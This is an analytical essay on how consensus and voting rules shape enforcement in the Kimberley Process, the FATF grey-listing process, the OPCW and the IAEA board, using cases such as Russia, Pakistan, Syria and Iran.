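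### The ban outside the scheme

The EU and its G7 partners, which could not act against Russian diamonds inside the scheme, had already banned direct imports of diamonds from Russia at the start of 2024. They later extended the ban to Russian stones cut and polished in other countries, and it now applies to non-industrial diamonds of half a carat or more. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2024) presents the ban as a response to Russia's continued objection to addressing the issue within the scheme.

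The Kimberley certificate was not much help in enforcing the G7 ban on Russian diamonds. It accompanies only rough diamonds, and it has to name a country of origin only if every stone in the parcel comes from the same country. Once traders mix stones from several countries or have them cut, the certificate no longer shows which are Russian. The G7 governments therefore needed their own way to trace origin.

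The EU first proposed sending diamonds through a single checkpoint in Antwerp, the Belgian trading center. African producers objected to the cost and the detour, and the EU agreed to allow checkpoints in producing countries such as Botswana. At the 2024 plenary, Bin Sulayem complained that these checkpoints would still be under European oversight, which he called "an affront to African sovereignty", JCK reported.

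Russia's finance ministry declared the separate origin checks a failure on the day the New Delhi plenary opened, arguing that they could not work because Russia's market share is too large (RBC, *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов*, 2026). The ministry has an obvious interest in saying so, but Russia did mine 31.5 million carats in 2025, about 32 percent of world output, worth $2.72 billion. The ban has not stopped production, but these figures don't measure how much less Russia earned per stone or how many diamonds reached G7 buyers through other countries.

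A club again pursued outside the universal body what it could not get inside, as with the interception of weapons shipments, which the United States dropped from Resolution 1540. This time the harm to the body was greater. African producers accused the EU of bypassing the scheme, which was one reason the 2025 talks went so badly. The ban also left its members with less to lose from a deadlock, since they had their own measure against Russia whatever the outcome in Dubai, while producers that depend on the reputation of the common certificate had no such alternative.

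### Changing how participants decide

Almost everyone involved has criticized the consensus rule. Bin Sulayem told the 2025 plenary that consensus could not be "a sanctuary for inaction", and the campaigners' coalition called for a "serious rethink" of how the scheme makes decisions. Neither statement proposes a particular voting rule. Bin Sulayem wanted to overcome the Western refusal, while the campaigners were also thinking of governments that use vetoes to protect themselves and one another.

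A vote might not have satisfied the campaigners. The African text had 30 participants in favor and six against, so it would have passed easily if adoption required two-thirds of those voting, over the objections of the states that wanted more. It would have failed if adoption required two-thirds of all 60 participants, which is 40. Either way, a majority that could adopt this text could also have rejected the inclusion of state forces.

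Such a change would itself need consensus, because the rule is part of the core document. Russia and the EU each have a good reason to refuse, since Russia would have to give up its protection against a finding on its own diamonds, and the EU would have to accept that producers could outvote it on the definition.

Some campaigners have concluded that they should seek improvements outside the scheme. In IPIS's *Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer to today's mineral governance*, a group of organizations including the coalition argues that companies should be responsible for checking their own supply chains, with regulation and independent audits to support this. A single large market can impose such duties on companies that sell there without the other participants' agreement. The organizations concede that company checks cannot guarantee security in mining areas, which depends on governments.

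## Enforcing by consensus: grey-listing in the Financial Action Task Force

Consensus has made it very hard for the Kimberley Process to act against a government with allies. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also decides by consensus, yet it regularly names countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Its grey list, officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, has included close partners of powerful members and several members. Turkey, a member, spent more than two and a half years on it. The FATF approved Pakistan's listing in 2018, days after China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had opposed it.

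Part of the explanation is who takes part in the decision. Paragraph 19 of FATF's mandate has the plenary make decisions by consensus, and only members belong to the plenary. FATF has 40 members, including two regional organizations (the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council), while more than 200 jurisdictions apply its standards. Most of these jurisdictions take part through nine regional bodies, whose representatives can attend even the closed sessions but do not count toward consensus. Uganda, for example, takes part through a regional body and is not a member. Its Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) states that the plenary makes every decision to list or delist a country by consensus of the members.

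FATF's small membership cannot be the whole explanation, because its 40 members include China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, which disagree about as much as the participants in the diamond scheme do. The two bodies also differ in what happens when members fail to agree.

### From evaluation to listing

FATF (2022) set out the procedures for its current, fifth round of evaluations. A team of assessors, officials from other countries, spends about three weeks in the country under evaluation. They rate how well its laws meet each of FATF's 40 recommendations and how well its system achieves 11 desired outcomes in practice.

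The plenary must refer the country to a committee called the International Co-operation Review Group (the review group) if the ratings meet any of these conditions:

- At least 15 of the 40 recommendations have a rating of "partially compliant" or "non-compliant".
- At least three of six core recommendations have such a rating. The six cover criminal laws against money laundering and terrorist financing, sanctions on terrorists, checks on customers, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
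- At least nine of the 11 outcomes have a rating of "low" or "moderate", including at least two "low".
- At least six of the 11 outcomes have a rating of "low".

A member or a regional body can also nominate a country without waiting for a bad evaluation.

If a referred country's financial sector is large enough to matter internationally, the country normally has a 12-month observation period to deal with its main weaknesses. A regional panel of officials then judges its progress. If the panel does not agree that the country has done enough, the panel draws up a revised action plan, and FATF asks the government for a political commitment to carry it out. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the grey list.

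If a government refuses the commitment or later falls far behind, FATF may issue a stronger statement asking members to have their banks apply extra checks. FATF can then call for countermeasures. In October 2026, the more severe list, commonly called the blacklist, consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. To leave the grey list, a country has to complete its plan and then host a visit by at least five officials, who check that the reforms are in place and likely to last.

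### What happens when members disagree

Under paragraph 109 of the 2022 procedures, the plenary can order changes to an evaluation report only by consensus. FATF renumbered the paragraph in October 2024 but kept the rule.

If assessors give a country 16 poor technical ratings and it needs fewer than 15 to avoid referral, its friends must persuade the plenary to raise two of them. One critic can block this, because FATF requires consensus to overrule its assessors. If the assessors' findings instead took effect only by consensus, one friend could reject all 16 ratings. According to U4's *The participation of low and middle-income countries*, a research summary from an anti-corruption center, FATF's consensus also leaves out the country under evaluation, even if it is a member. The Kimberley Process makes no such exception.

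The same approach applies to several later steps, though not to all of them.

| Question before the members | Result if they cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Should the plenary change a rating in an evaluation report? | The assessors' rating stands |
| Should the review group take up a country that meets the referral conditions? | Referral is automatic |
| Should it take up a country that someone has nominated? | No review begins |
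| Should the plenary change a proposal on which the regional panel agrees? | The proposal goes forward unchanged |
| Has a country under review done enough to leave? | It stays under review |
| Should FATF issue a new public statement about a country? | No new statement appears, and any existing one remains |

The default outcome therefore usually keeps the process moving toward a listing, or keeps a listed country where it is. But nominations and public statements need everyone's agreement, so a country's friends could in principle let the whole process run and then block the announcement. Members must also adopt each evaluation report. If they do not, the assessors revise it and the plenary may have to take it up again at its next meeting, so a determined group can at least cause delay.

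The meetings are closed, so any explanation of why friendly governments rarely block the announcement is partly inference. By that stage, the assessors have published their ratings, the country has had a year to respond, and a panel from its own region has found its progress inadequate. A government that objected would be disputing a detailed technical record for another country, in front of colleagues who will later evaluate its own banks.

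The rule protects the assessors' ratings whether they are too harsh or too generous, which gives governments a strong reason to press their case before the report reaches the plenary. An evaluated country can do so formally by commenting on two drafts and meeting the assessors to discuss unresolved points. U4 reports that David Lewis, formerly FATF's top official, complained after leaving about the pressure that governments also put on its secretariat behind the scenes. Lobbying continues under the rule, but some of it happens earlier and in front of people who have to justify a rating in writing.

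### Members and their friends on the list

The procedure has produced listings that a simple theory of consensus would not predict.

| Jurisdiction | Connection to the plenary | Listed | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Member | October 2021 | June 2024 |
| United Arab Emirates | Belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, a member | March 2022 | February 2024 |
| South Africa | Member | February 2023 | October 2025 |
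| Bulgaria | EU state; the European Commission is a member | October 2023 | October 2026 |
| Kuwait | Belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council | February 2026 | Still listed |

The United Arab Emirates is a major financial center with close ties to the United States and European governments. Bulgaria had 14 fellow EU governments in the plenary, as well as the Commission. Any of these governments or the Commission could have objected to the public statement. Turkey and South Africa could have objected to their own listings, if members counted the objection of the country concerned.

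FATF continued to list countries through 2026. In February it added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF calls for enhanced due diligence and countermeasures*. In June it added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and Namibia (FATF, 2026). At the most recent plenary, which ended on 30 October, it removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco, according to a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime agency relayed in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Vietnam stayed on the list with a warning about its slow reforms, Ghosh and Strohecker (2026) reported for Reuters in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*.

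FATF's record is weaker with the largest economies. Of the 65 jurisdictions it put on one of its two lists between 2010 and 2020, none belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. Some imbalance is expected because rich countries tend to have better-funded regulators. But the referral conditions depend on how many weaknesses a country has, not on how much dirty money flows through each one. A small economy with many minor gaps is therefore listed even when a large one with a single serious gap is not.

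### Pakistan, February 2018

Pakistan had already been on the grey list from 2012 to 2015. In January 2018 the United States and the United Kingdom nominated it again, and France and Germany joined them. According to The Hindu, they argued that Pakistan had laws against terrorist financing but did not enforce them effectively. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, describes the more specific concern that the militant leader Hafiz Saeed and organizations under UN sanctions could still operate and raise money.

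Because this was a nomination, the default favored Pakistan. At the review group's meeting on Tuesday 20 February, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected, and the proposal failed. The Hindu also lists the Gulf Cooperation Council countries as objectors, and Sharma, reporting for India's Tribune News Service, adds Russia. Pakistan's foreign minister announced a three-month reprieve and thanked the countries that had helped.

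The United States secured a second discussion on Thursday night. According to The Hindu's sources, the Americans had by then lobbied Saudi Arabia, the Germans the Gulf states and the Indians Russia. Both Indian reports link China's change of position to FATF's vice-presidency, although Sharma wrote that China needed support to get the post, while The Hindu reported that it already had the post. Pakistan had also been lobbying. Shortly before the meeting, it extended its anti-terrorism law to everyone on the UN's list. It also announced a deployment of troops to Saudi Arabia, which Dawn describes as part of an effort to win the Gulf vote.

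China and Saudi Arabia stayed silent in the second discussion. Under consensus, their silence was enough for the grey-listing to go ahead, and neither government had to vote against Pakistan. A recorded vote might have been harder for the sponsors to win, because each of Pakistan's friends would have had to choose a side in public. Consensus made it easier for two objectors to give up, although it is usually described as helping objectors.

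That left Turkey, and accounts differ on what it did. Dawn's source called it the only country still opposing the motion, whereas The Hindu reported that nobody objected when the chair asked. Both may be right if Turkey argued against the listing but let it pass at the end. In that case it had a veto and chose not to use it, probably because it would have stood alone against the United States and three large European members over another country's problem. Alternatively, Turkey may have objected and the chair went ahead anyway. Pakistan's interior minister publicly thanked Turkey for standing by his country, which fits either version.

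Pakistan formally joined the list in June 2018, after agreeing to an action plan. From then on it would stay listed unless there was general agreement, including India's, to remove it, just as sanctions on Iraq stayed in force unless the Security Council agreed to lift them. Pakistan did not get that agreement until October 2022.

### How many objections it takes

People who follow FATF closely have reported that, in practice, it takes three or four objecting members to stop a proposal. U4 says that each member has a veto in practice. FATF's mandate requires consensus but does not define it, which leaves the question open.

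The known cases are consistent with the report that it takes three or four objections to block a proposal, but they do not prove it. The proposal to grey-list Pakistan failed in the first discussion, when at least three members objected, and passed in the second, when at most one did. There is no public record of a proposal that failed because of one or two objections, or of one that passed over a formal objection.

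The written procedures offer a small piece of supporting evidence. After experts report on a country's progress since its evaluation and members comment on the draft, the revised report goes to a meeting for discussion only if two or more delegations, not counting the country's own, raise concerns about the same point. Otherwise, FATF circulates the report for written approval. This rule doesn't determine what members can block, but it shows that they have agreed not to let a single delegation force a discussion.

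ANI reported that Marcus Pleyer, FATF's president in 2021, said "not only one country" makes the decision. He was answering a question about whether politics had kept Pakistan on the list, and he meant that no single country could put another there. His remark is therefore not further evidence on whether a single country could keep another off.

A government planning a nomination should probably assume that three objectors will defeat it and that a lone objector will give way. Outsiders cannot tell whether two would be enough to block it. If the practice is as reported, FATF is a weaker example of enforcement by consensus, because a rule under which it takes three or four objectors to block a decision is closer to requiring a very large majority.

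### What a listing costs

Grey-listing harms a country mainly through the reactions of banks and investors. FATF members do not have to agree on a separate penalty, which the country's allies could block. Once the listing is public, each bank decides how carefully to check customers from that country and whether to serve them at all. According to U4, Australian and American banks closed Vanuatu's accounts after it was listed.

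The best-known estimate of the cost of grey-listing comes from a 2021 study by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold for the International Monetary Fund. They used data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and machine learning to separate the effect of listing from other influences on capital flows. They found a large and statistically significant fall in inflows. U4 puts the average loss at 7.9 percent of foreign direct investment, but the study is more often cited for a broader figure, a fall in all capital inflows equal to 7.6 percent of GDP.

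These two figures sound alike but describe losses of very different sizes. If a country's foreign direct investment is normally worth 4 percent of its GDP, losing 7.9 percent of that investment costs about 0.3 percent of GDP. The loss described by the broader figure is more than twenty times as large. The strength of any argument from the study that listing is powerful, or that it is cruel, therefore depends on which figure is used.

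Even a careful method may overstate the effect of grey-listing, because countries are often listed when other things are going wrong. FATF listed Lebanon in October 2024, five years after its banking system collapsed, and many foreign banks had already cut ties with the country. Pakistan's experience also suggests that the cost varies. According to Dawn, its listing from 2012 to 2015 did not stop it from selling bonds abroad, borrowing from international lenders or trading, but it did make transactions more expensive. Governments may fear listing more than the actual losses warrant, and FATF benefits from that fear whether or not it is justified.

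### Russia, and a second attempt on Pakistan

FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. The mandate leaves membership to the plenary, which decides by consensus, so China and India must have let the suspension through. Russia presumably did not consent, so the other members must have treated its objection as irrelevant. By contrast, Russia still has a veto in the diamond scheme.

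Ukraine asked FATF to blacklist Russia, and in October 2024 the plenary discussed the proposal without adopting it. O'Donoghue's *Russia avoids FATF's 'blacklist' despite Ukraine pressure* cites a Reuters report that China, India, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were among the countries that rejected it. One source told Reuters that FATF had postponed the matter to gather more evidence. South Africa was itself on the grey list at the time, so a listed member can evidently still take part in decisions about listing others. In June 2026 Russia remained suspended from FATF but was not on the blacklist.

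When FATF suspends a member, that member loses its place in meetings, and its government loses influence and prestige. By blacklisting Russia, FATF would have warned banks everywhere to treat Russian business as dangerous, including banks in China and India that handle much of it. The members with the most to lose from blacklisting were reportedly among those that objected.

The other failed attempt concerned Pakistan. In June 2025 its defense minister, Khawaja Asif, announced that the review group had declined to put the country back on the grey list "despite all the conspiracies of India and Israel". Dawn (2025) reports that he credited China, Turkey and Japan. Asif had a strong interest in presenting the result as a victory over India, and India has an equally strong interest in how people see Pakistan. Neither government is therefore a reliable source on what the group discussed, how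 close the attempt came to succeeding, or whether the other members refused for political reasons or because the evidence was weak.

If Asif's account is roughly right, it fits the pattern of the other cases. FATF acts most reliably when a bad evaluation starts the process and the process then continues by default. When a few governments want action against a particular country for their own reasons, they need everyone's agreement from the beginning, and the result depends on who has more influence at the time. Russia's case and both of Pakistan's were of this kind, which is why the 2018 listing of Pakistan reflects American and German diplomacy more than FATF's rules.

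### A lower threshold that members blocked

In 2019 FATF began reviewing its procedures. One proposal would have sent a country to the review group for a single "low" rating on any of the 11 outcomes. At first it would have applied only to FATF's members. Supporters, including Britain and several regional bodies, wanted a way to press large economies that performed well overall but had one or two serious gaps. The proposal would have sent the United States to the review group in 2016 because it did not require reliable information on who really owned companies. Austria, Canada, China and Saudi Arabia might also have faced a deeper review.

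According to people familiar with the talks, the proposal had considerable support, but members blocked it. One person present thought their objections "seemed self-interested". Members also rejected a plan to add two recommendations on the ownership of companies and trusts to the core six. Some delegations feared that a longer core list would make each item count for less, which was a respectable argument against the plan.

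The new procedures of April 2022 still tightened the rules in other ways. They lowered the number of poor technical ratings that triggers a referral from 20 to 15, and they cut the time for correcting the main weaknesses from five years to three. But the members did not agree to the one change that would have made more of them subject to referral. Changing the conditions for referral requires consensus, so the existing rules on this point continued to apply and protected those members.

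This is freezing rather than dilution, since nothing became weaker. It is also the clearest case in FATF's record of members using consensus to stop a standard from becoming stricter. The states responsible were existing members, and newcomers played no part. If anything, the regional bodies, which speak for states without a vote, favoured the stricter rule.

### The relief for poor countries

In October 2024 the members changed which referred countries get a full review. Previously a country needed a financial sector of at least $5 billion. The review group now gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and countries whose financial sector exceeds $10 billion, measured by broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits) (FATF 2024). Countries on the UN's list of least developed countries receive special treatment even above that size and get two years of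 observation instead of one. FATF expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it would list in the coming round.

FATF has described the special treatment in two inconsistent ways. Under its public announcement, a least developed country gets priority for review only if FATF agrees that the country poses a significant risk. Under the procedures of October 2024, such a country with more than $10 billion escapes active review only if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. A single member could therefore keep the country out of review under the announcement's wording, but keep it in review under the procedures. The procedures are the better guide to practice, but FATF amended them again in June 2026 (FATF 2022), so officials from these countries should check the current text.

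The change diluted the standard by narrowing the scope of enforcement. The 40 recommendations still apply to every country, and assessors still evaluate poor countries. But publishing a rule that makes some countries less likely to be listed could help criminals choose where to move their money.

The stronger case is for calling the change proportionate. A financial sector of a few billion dollars cannot absorb very large sums without someone noticing, and a small regulator that has to satisfy FATF has less time for everything else. The countries that gained also had no vote they could use to demand the change. The members chose to relax a rule whose burden on others outweighed its benefit. They could reverse the change if money began to flow to the countries they had spared, but that would again require consensus.

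FATF's president at the time, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, presented the reform as stricter for members, who would now enter the process automatically if they met the conditions for referral. "This is raising the bar for the membership," she said, according to AML Intelligence. The change probably made little practical difference, because even the smallest member economies have financial sectors well above $10 billion and would have qualified for review anyway. Tom Keatinge, of a London security institute, made a related criticism in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), arguing that relief for poorer countries should come with higher standards for the international financial centers that still help illicit money flow.

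### A counterexample to which claim?

FATF's record is evidence that a consensus body can punish countries with allies among its members. Members with conflicting interests have repeatedly listed one another's partners, and occasionally one another. They could do so because failure to agree usually leaves an unfavorable finding in place, because the country concerned does not appear to have a veto, and probably because one or two objectors are not enough to block a decision.

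FATF's experience is much weaker evidence about universal adoption, because most of the states that adopted its standard never gained a vote on it and did so mainly because staying out could put them on a list. Some scholars defend this arrangement with the same reasoning as the common objection to universal adoption. U4 cites one argument that giving every jurisdiction an equal vote could lead to a "watering down" of the recommendations. In 2021, a UN panel on financial integrity proposed an inclusive body in which every state would have a formal voice. Nobody has tried this, so FATF's experience cannot show which side is right.

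The members have let non-members express their views without giving them votes. In June 2026, Jamaica and Nigeria attended as individual guest countries, and the new Global Strategy Group, an advisory body that brings together the chairs of the regional bodies, met for the first time.

FATF has kept its standard current partly because it has kept the number of voting members small. Its members revised the recommendations in 1996, 2001, 2003 and 2012, extending them to terrorist financing in 2001. They have since changed individual recommendations, including one in June 2026 on keeping sanctions from blocking humanitarian aid. The Kimberley Process, whose membership is only about 50 percent larger, has never managed to change its central definition.

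The drawback is poor compliance. The UN's special adviser on Africa found that some governments rushed laws through under threat of listing and then backed away from applying them, for lack of money, expertise or political will. FATF's evaluations exist largely to catch laws that are passed but not applied. African countries have a particular complaint, since South Africa is the only one with a seat in the plenary. Members fall short too. When FATF's ministers renewed its mandate in 2019, they admitted that few countries anywhere had fully shown that their authorities could find out who owned a company. Members later refused to make their own rules for referral stricter on company ownership.

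## Outvoting holdouts: the chemical weapons and nuclear agencies

Most of the states that FATF judges never had a vote on its rules or its lists. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives each of its 193 member states a vote, including any accused of breaking the treaty. Syria voted against its own suspension in April 2021 and lost by 87 votes to 15. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has about 180 members but leaves decisions on breaches to a 35-seat Board of Governors, whose majority has outvoted Russia and China over Iran four times since June 2025.

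### How each agency reaches a vote

Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference of all members can outvote objectors on a matter of substance by two-thirds of those voting if a 24-hour search for consensus fails. Procedural questions need only a simple majority, but members cannot avoid the higher threshold by calling a disputed question procedural, because that decision also takes a two-thirds vote.

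Three important decisions passed this way, over objections that would have stopped them under a consensus rule.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Have the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 | 71 |
| April 2021 | Suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 68 |
| December 2021 | Reject the use of aerosolised nerve-acting chemicals in law enforcement | 85 | 10 | 64 |

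None of these majorities reached 97 states, half of the membership. If the convention required two-thirds of all members, each proposal would have needed 129 votes and all three would have failed. On Syria's suspension, 34 states abstained and 57 took no part. Many governments evidently did not want to defend Syria or offend Russia, and the rule let them stay out without protecting either country.

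The IAEA's threshold is lower. Its board decides most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting, with no compulsory delay. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, and the board can decide by simple majority to require two-thirds for other kinds of question. A state under investigation often has no seat on the board, and Iran had none in any of the votes described below. Members that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote, which happened to one member in June 2026, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

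### An inquiry that Russia had vetoed

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. The OPCW could still establish that a chemical attack had taken place, but it had no mandate to name the attacker.

Britain and other governments called a special session of the conference, which voted on 27 June 2018 to give the job to the OPCW's staff. Russia objected that the treaty gave the conference no such power and would have to be amended first. Supporters relied on the conference's existing authority to take measures to ensure compliance. The supporters had the better argument, because the decision gave the staff a new task without requiring members to do anything they had not already agreed to. Opponents tried again that November by voting against the budget that would pay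 for the work, and lost 99 to 27.

In its first report, in April 2020, the new team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Latamenah in 2017. Syria had not cooperated, so the investigators relied on samples, witnesses and other evidence available without its consent. The vote therefore achieved what its sponsors wanted, even though Syria and a permanent member of the Security Council opposed it throughout.

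### Suspending Syria and letting it back

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Latamenah attacks. When Syria did not, the conference suspended it in April 2021. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that 15 states voted against the suspension, including Russia, China and Iran. Syria lost its vote in the conference and the council, along with other rights, but its treaty duties continued. Newsday describes the suspension as the first such sanction on a member.

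The suspension had little visible effect on Bashar al-Assad's government. The government lost influence within the OPCW, but that influence had not been giving it much protection, and it did not meet the conditions for lifting the suspension in the more than three years before it fell in December 2024. Cooperation improved because Syria had a new government. The vote can't be credited with the change of government, although it did give the new one an incentive to cooperate.

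The conditions for lifting the suspension then became a problem. Under the 2021 decision, it would end only when the OPCW's director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure on the council's list. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) records that in November 2025 the conference authorized the Executive Council to restore Syria's rights "taking into account any progress made", so the council no longer had to wait for all the work to be finished. The conference added that the decision set no precedent, but the next suspended state will probably cite it.

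Syria regained its full rights on 9 July 2026. According to DW, the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances". Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Qatar submitted the decision, 66 other states co-sponsored it and the council adopted it by consensus. The earlier decision to punish Syria had required a vote. If a member had objected this time, the council could still have restored Syria's rights by a two-thirds vote, whereas Pakistan could leave FATF's grey list only with general agreement.

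### Adding to what members must do

The convention's schedules list chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands then proposed adding Novichok agents to the strictest schedule, and Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, proposed additions of its own. In November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The additions, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in June 2020.

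Article XV makes it easier to agree on changes to these lists. If the Executive Council recommends a change, it is adopted unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the proposal goes to the conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority. The change then applies to every member, including those that voted against it. A state that opposed the Novichok listing could therefore have expected to lose. This may have encouraged agreement, but so did the listing of chemicals that Russia had proposed.

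The treaty's main articles are much harder to change. An amendment needs the support of a majority of all members at a special conference, and a single negative vote defeats it. States that joined the convention therefore agreed in advance that a majority could update the technical lists but could not rewrite members' basic obligations. The lists are the part of the chemical weapons standard that goes out of date fastest, and they are much less likely to freeze as the Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds has.

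The decision of December 2021 fell between these two procedures. The convention allows some toxic chemicals, such as tear gas, for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theater by pumping in an aerosol that acts on the central nervous system, and more than 120 hostages died. The conference voted 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, to record its understanding that spraying chemicals of this kind is not consistent with law enforcement purposes. Because the decision only interprets an existing exception, a state that voted against it can still claim that the exception covers these chemicals. That claim would now contradict the stated view of 85 governments, which makes it harder to defend politically but does not quite rule it out legally.

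The IAEA's board has even less power over a state's obligations. A country's safeguards agreement sets out how inspectors check that the country is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Additional Protocol, which is optional, gives them wider access, including to places the country has not declared. Iran signed the protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it. The IAEA director general's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), says that Iran applied it voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 until February 2021.

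The board's resolution of 20 November 2025 reflects this difference. It states that Iran "must comply fully" with its safeguards agreement but only "calls upon" Iran to act in accordance with the protocol, which no board majority could make obligatory.

### Finding a state in breach

The IAEA's statute requires the board to report a breach of safeguards to the agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The table shows the main votes on North Korea and Iran, with the positions of the two permanent Council members most likely to object.

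| Date | Decision | For, against, abstained | Russia and China | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea is in breach; report it | 28, 2, 4 | Russia for, China against | The Security Council urged compliance but imposed no sanctions |
| September 2005 | Iran is in breach; report it later | 22, 1, 12 | Both abstained | The board voted to report Iran four months later |
| February 2006 | Report Iran | 27, 3, 5 | Both for | Iran stopped applying the protocol; the Security Council imposed sanctions that December |
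| June 2025 | Iran is in breach; report it later | 19, 3, 11 | Both against | Israel attacked the next day; Iran suspended cooperation in July |
| November 2025 | Iran must account for its uranium | 19, 3, 12 | Both against | Iran formally ended an agreement on inspections |
| June 2026 | Iran must give information and access | 21, 3, 10 | Both against | Iran allowed no inspections in the next reporting period |
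| September 2026 | Report Iran | 23, 3, 8 | Both against | The Security Council met in October; inspectors visited only one site |

The first case began when the agency suspected that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 it asked for a special inspection of two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the required three months' notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board found North Korea in breach on 1 April. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it was due to take effect. A year later, when the board cut off most technical assistance, North Korea left the agency.

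The United States and North Korea made a deal in October 1994 that froze plutonium production for about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The board's vote had helped make the dispute an international priority, but it never got inspectors into the two waste sites.

The IAEA board's finding against Iran on 12 June 2025 concerned old activities. The board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), cited the director general's conclusion that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, which had been part of an undeclared program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had been given about six years to explain uranium particles found by inspectors, but the agency still could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared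 stocks or hidden.

SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports a vote of 19 to 3, with Burkina Faso, Russia and China voting against. Because abstentions did not count, 12 votes would have been enough. The board had seven votes to spare, so neither Iran's allies nor the undecided members had enough leverage to demand a weaker finding.

### Inspectors still need to get in

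Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and the United States joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Inspectors did not visit a nuclear facility in Iran again until 27 August, when they returned to the Bushehr power plant, which the strikes had not damaged.

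The two sides agreed in Cairo on 9 September on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. By 19 November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, according to the director general's statement for the IAEA (2025). The board adopted its next resolution the following day, and Iran announced that the Cairo agreement was over. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, points out that Iran had already called the agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out. The vote therefore ended an agreement that Iran was not following, but it gave Iran a reason not to return to it.

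Relations got worse in 2026. Iran told the agency in a letter dated 2 February that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", Newsday reported. A new war with the United States began on 28 February. The board's resolution of 10 June, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), demanded complete information on Iran's nuclear material and all the access needed to check it. Iran responded by preventing all inspections in the next reporting period, according to the sponsors' September statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026).

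After the September referral, inspectors returned to Bushehr but nowhere else. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The four sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) responded at that month's board meeting with a joint statement accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

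The agency's rules set a goal of checking highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not checked Iran's for about a year and a half. Before the strikes, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. If enriched further, that would be enough for as many as ten bombs. Four votes have established that Iran must account to the agency for this material, but Iran has not done so.

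### The veto comes back

The agency has few penalties of its own. The board can cut off technical help and can recommend that the general conference suspend a member. Binding economic sanctions must come from the Security Council, where five states can veto them.

In February 2006, Russia and China voted with the majority on the IAEA board. The Security Council then required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply. In September 2026, Russia and China voted no in Vienna and joined Iran in a statement condemning the referral, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Security Council discussed the referral on 27 October. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls it largely symbolic because Russia or China could veto new sanctions.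 The permanent members' votes are therefore a better guide to the effect of a board vote than the size of the majority.

However, Russia and China did not prevent the old sanctions from returning in September 2025. The Security Council had suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal, but any party to the deal could bring them back by complaining of a serious breach. They would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which France, Britain or the United States could veto. Russia and Iran dispute that the procedure was lawful.

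A year later, the default favored Iran. The mandate of the Council's panel of experts on the sanctions would lapse unless the Council renewed it by 26 September 2026. Eleven of the 15 members voted for renewal and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The panel lost its mandate for the same reason the sanctions had returned, which was that the Council did not make the decision needed to prevent it.

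### Does voting politicize a technical agency?

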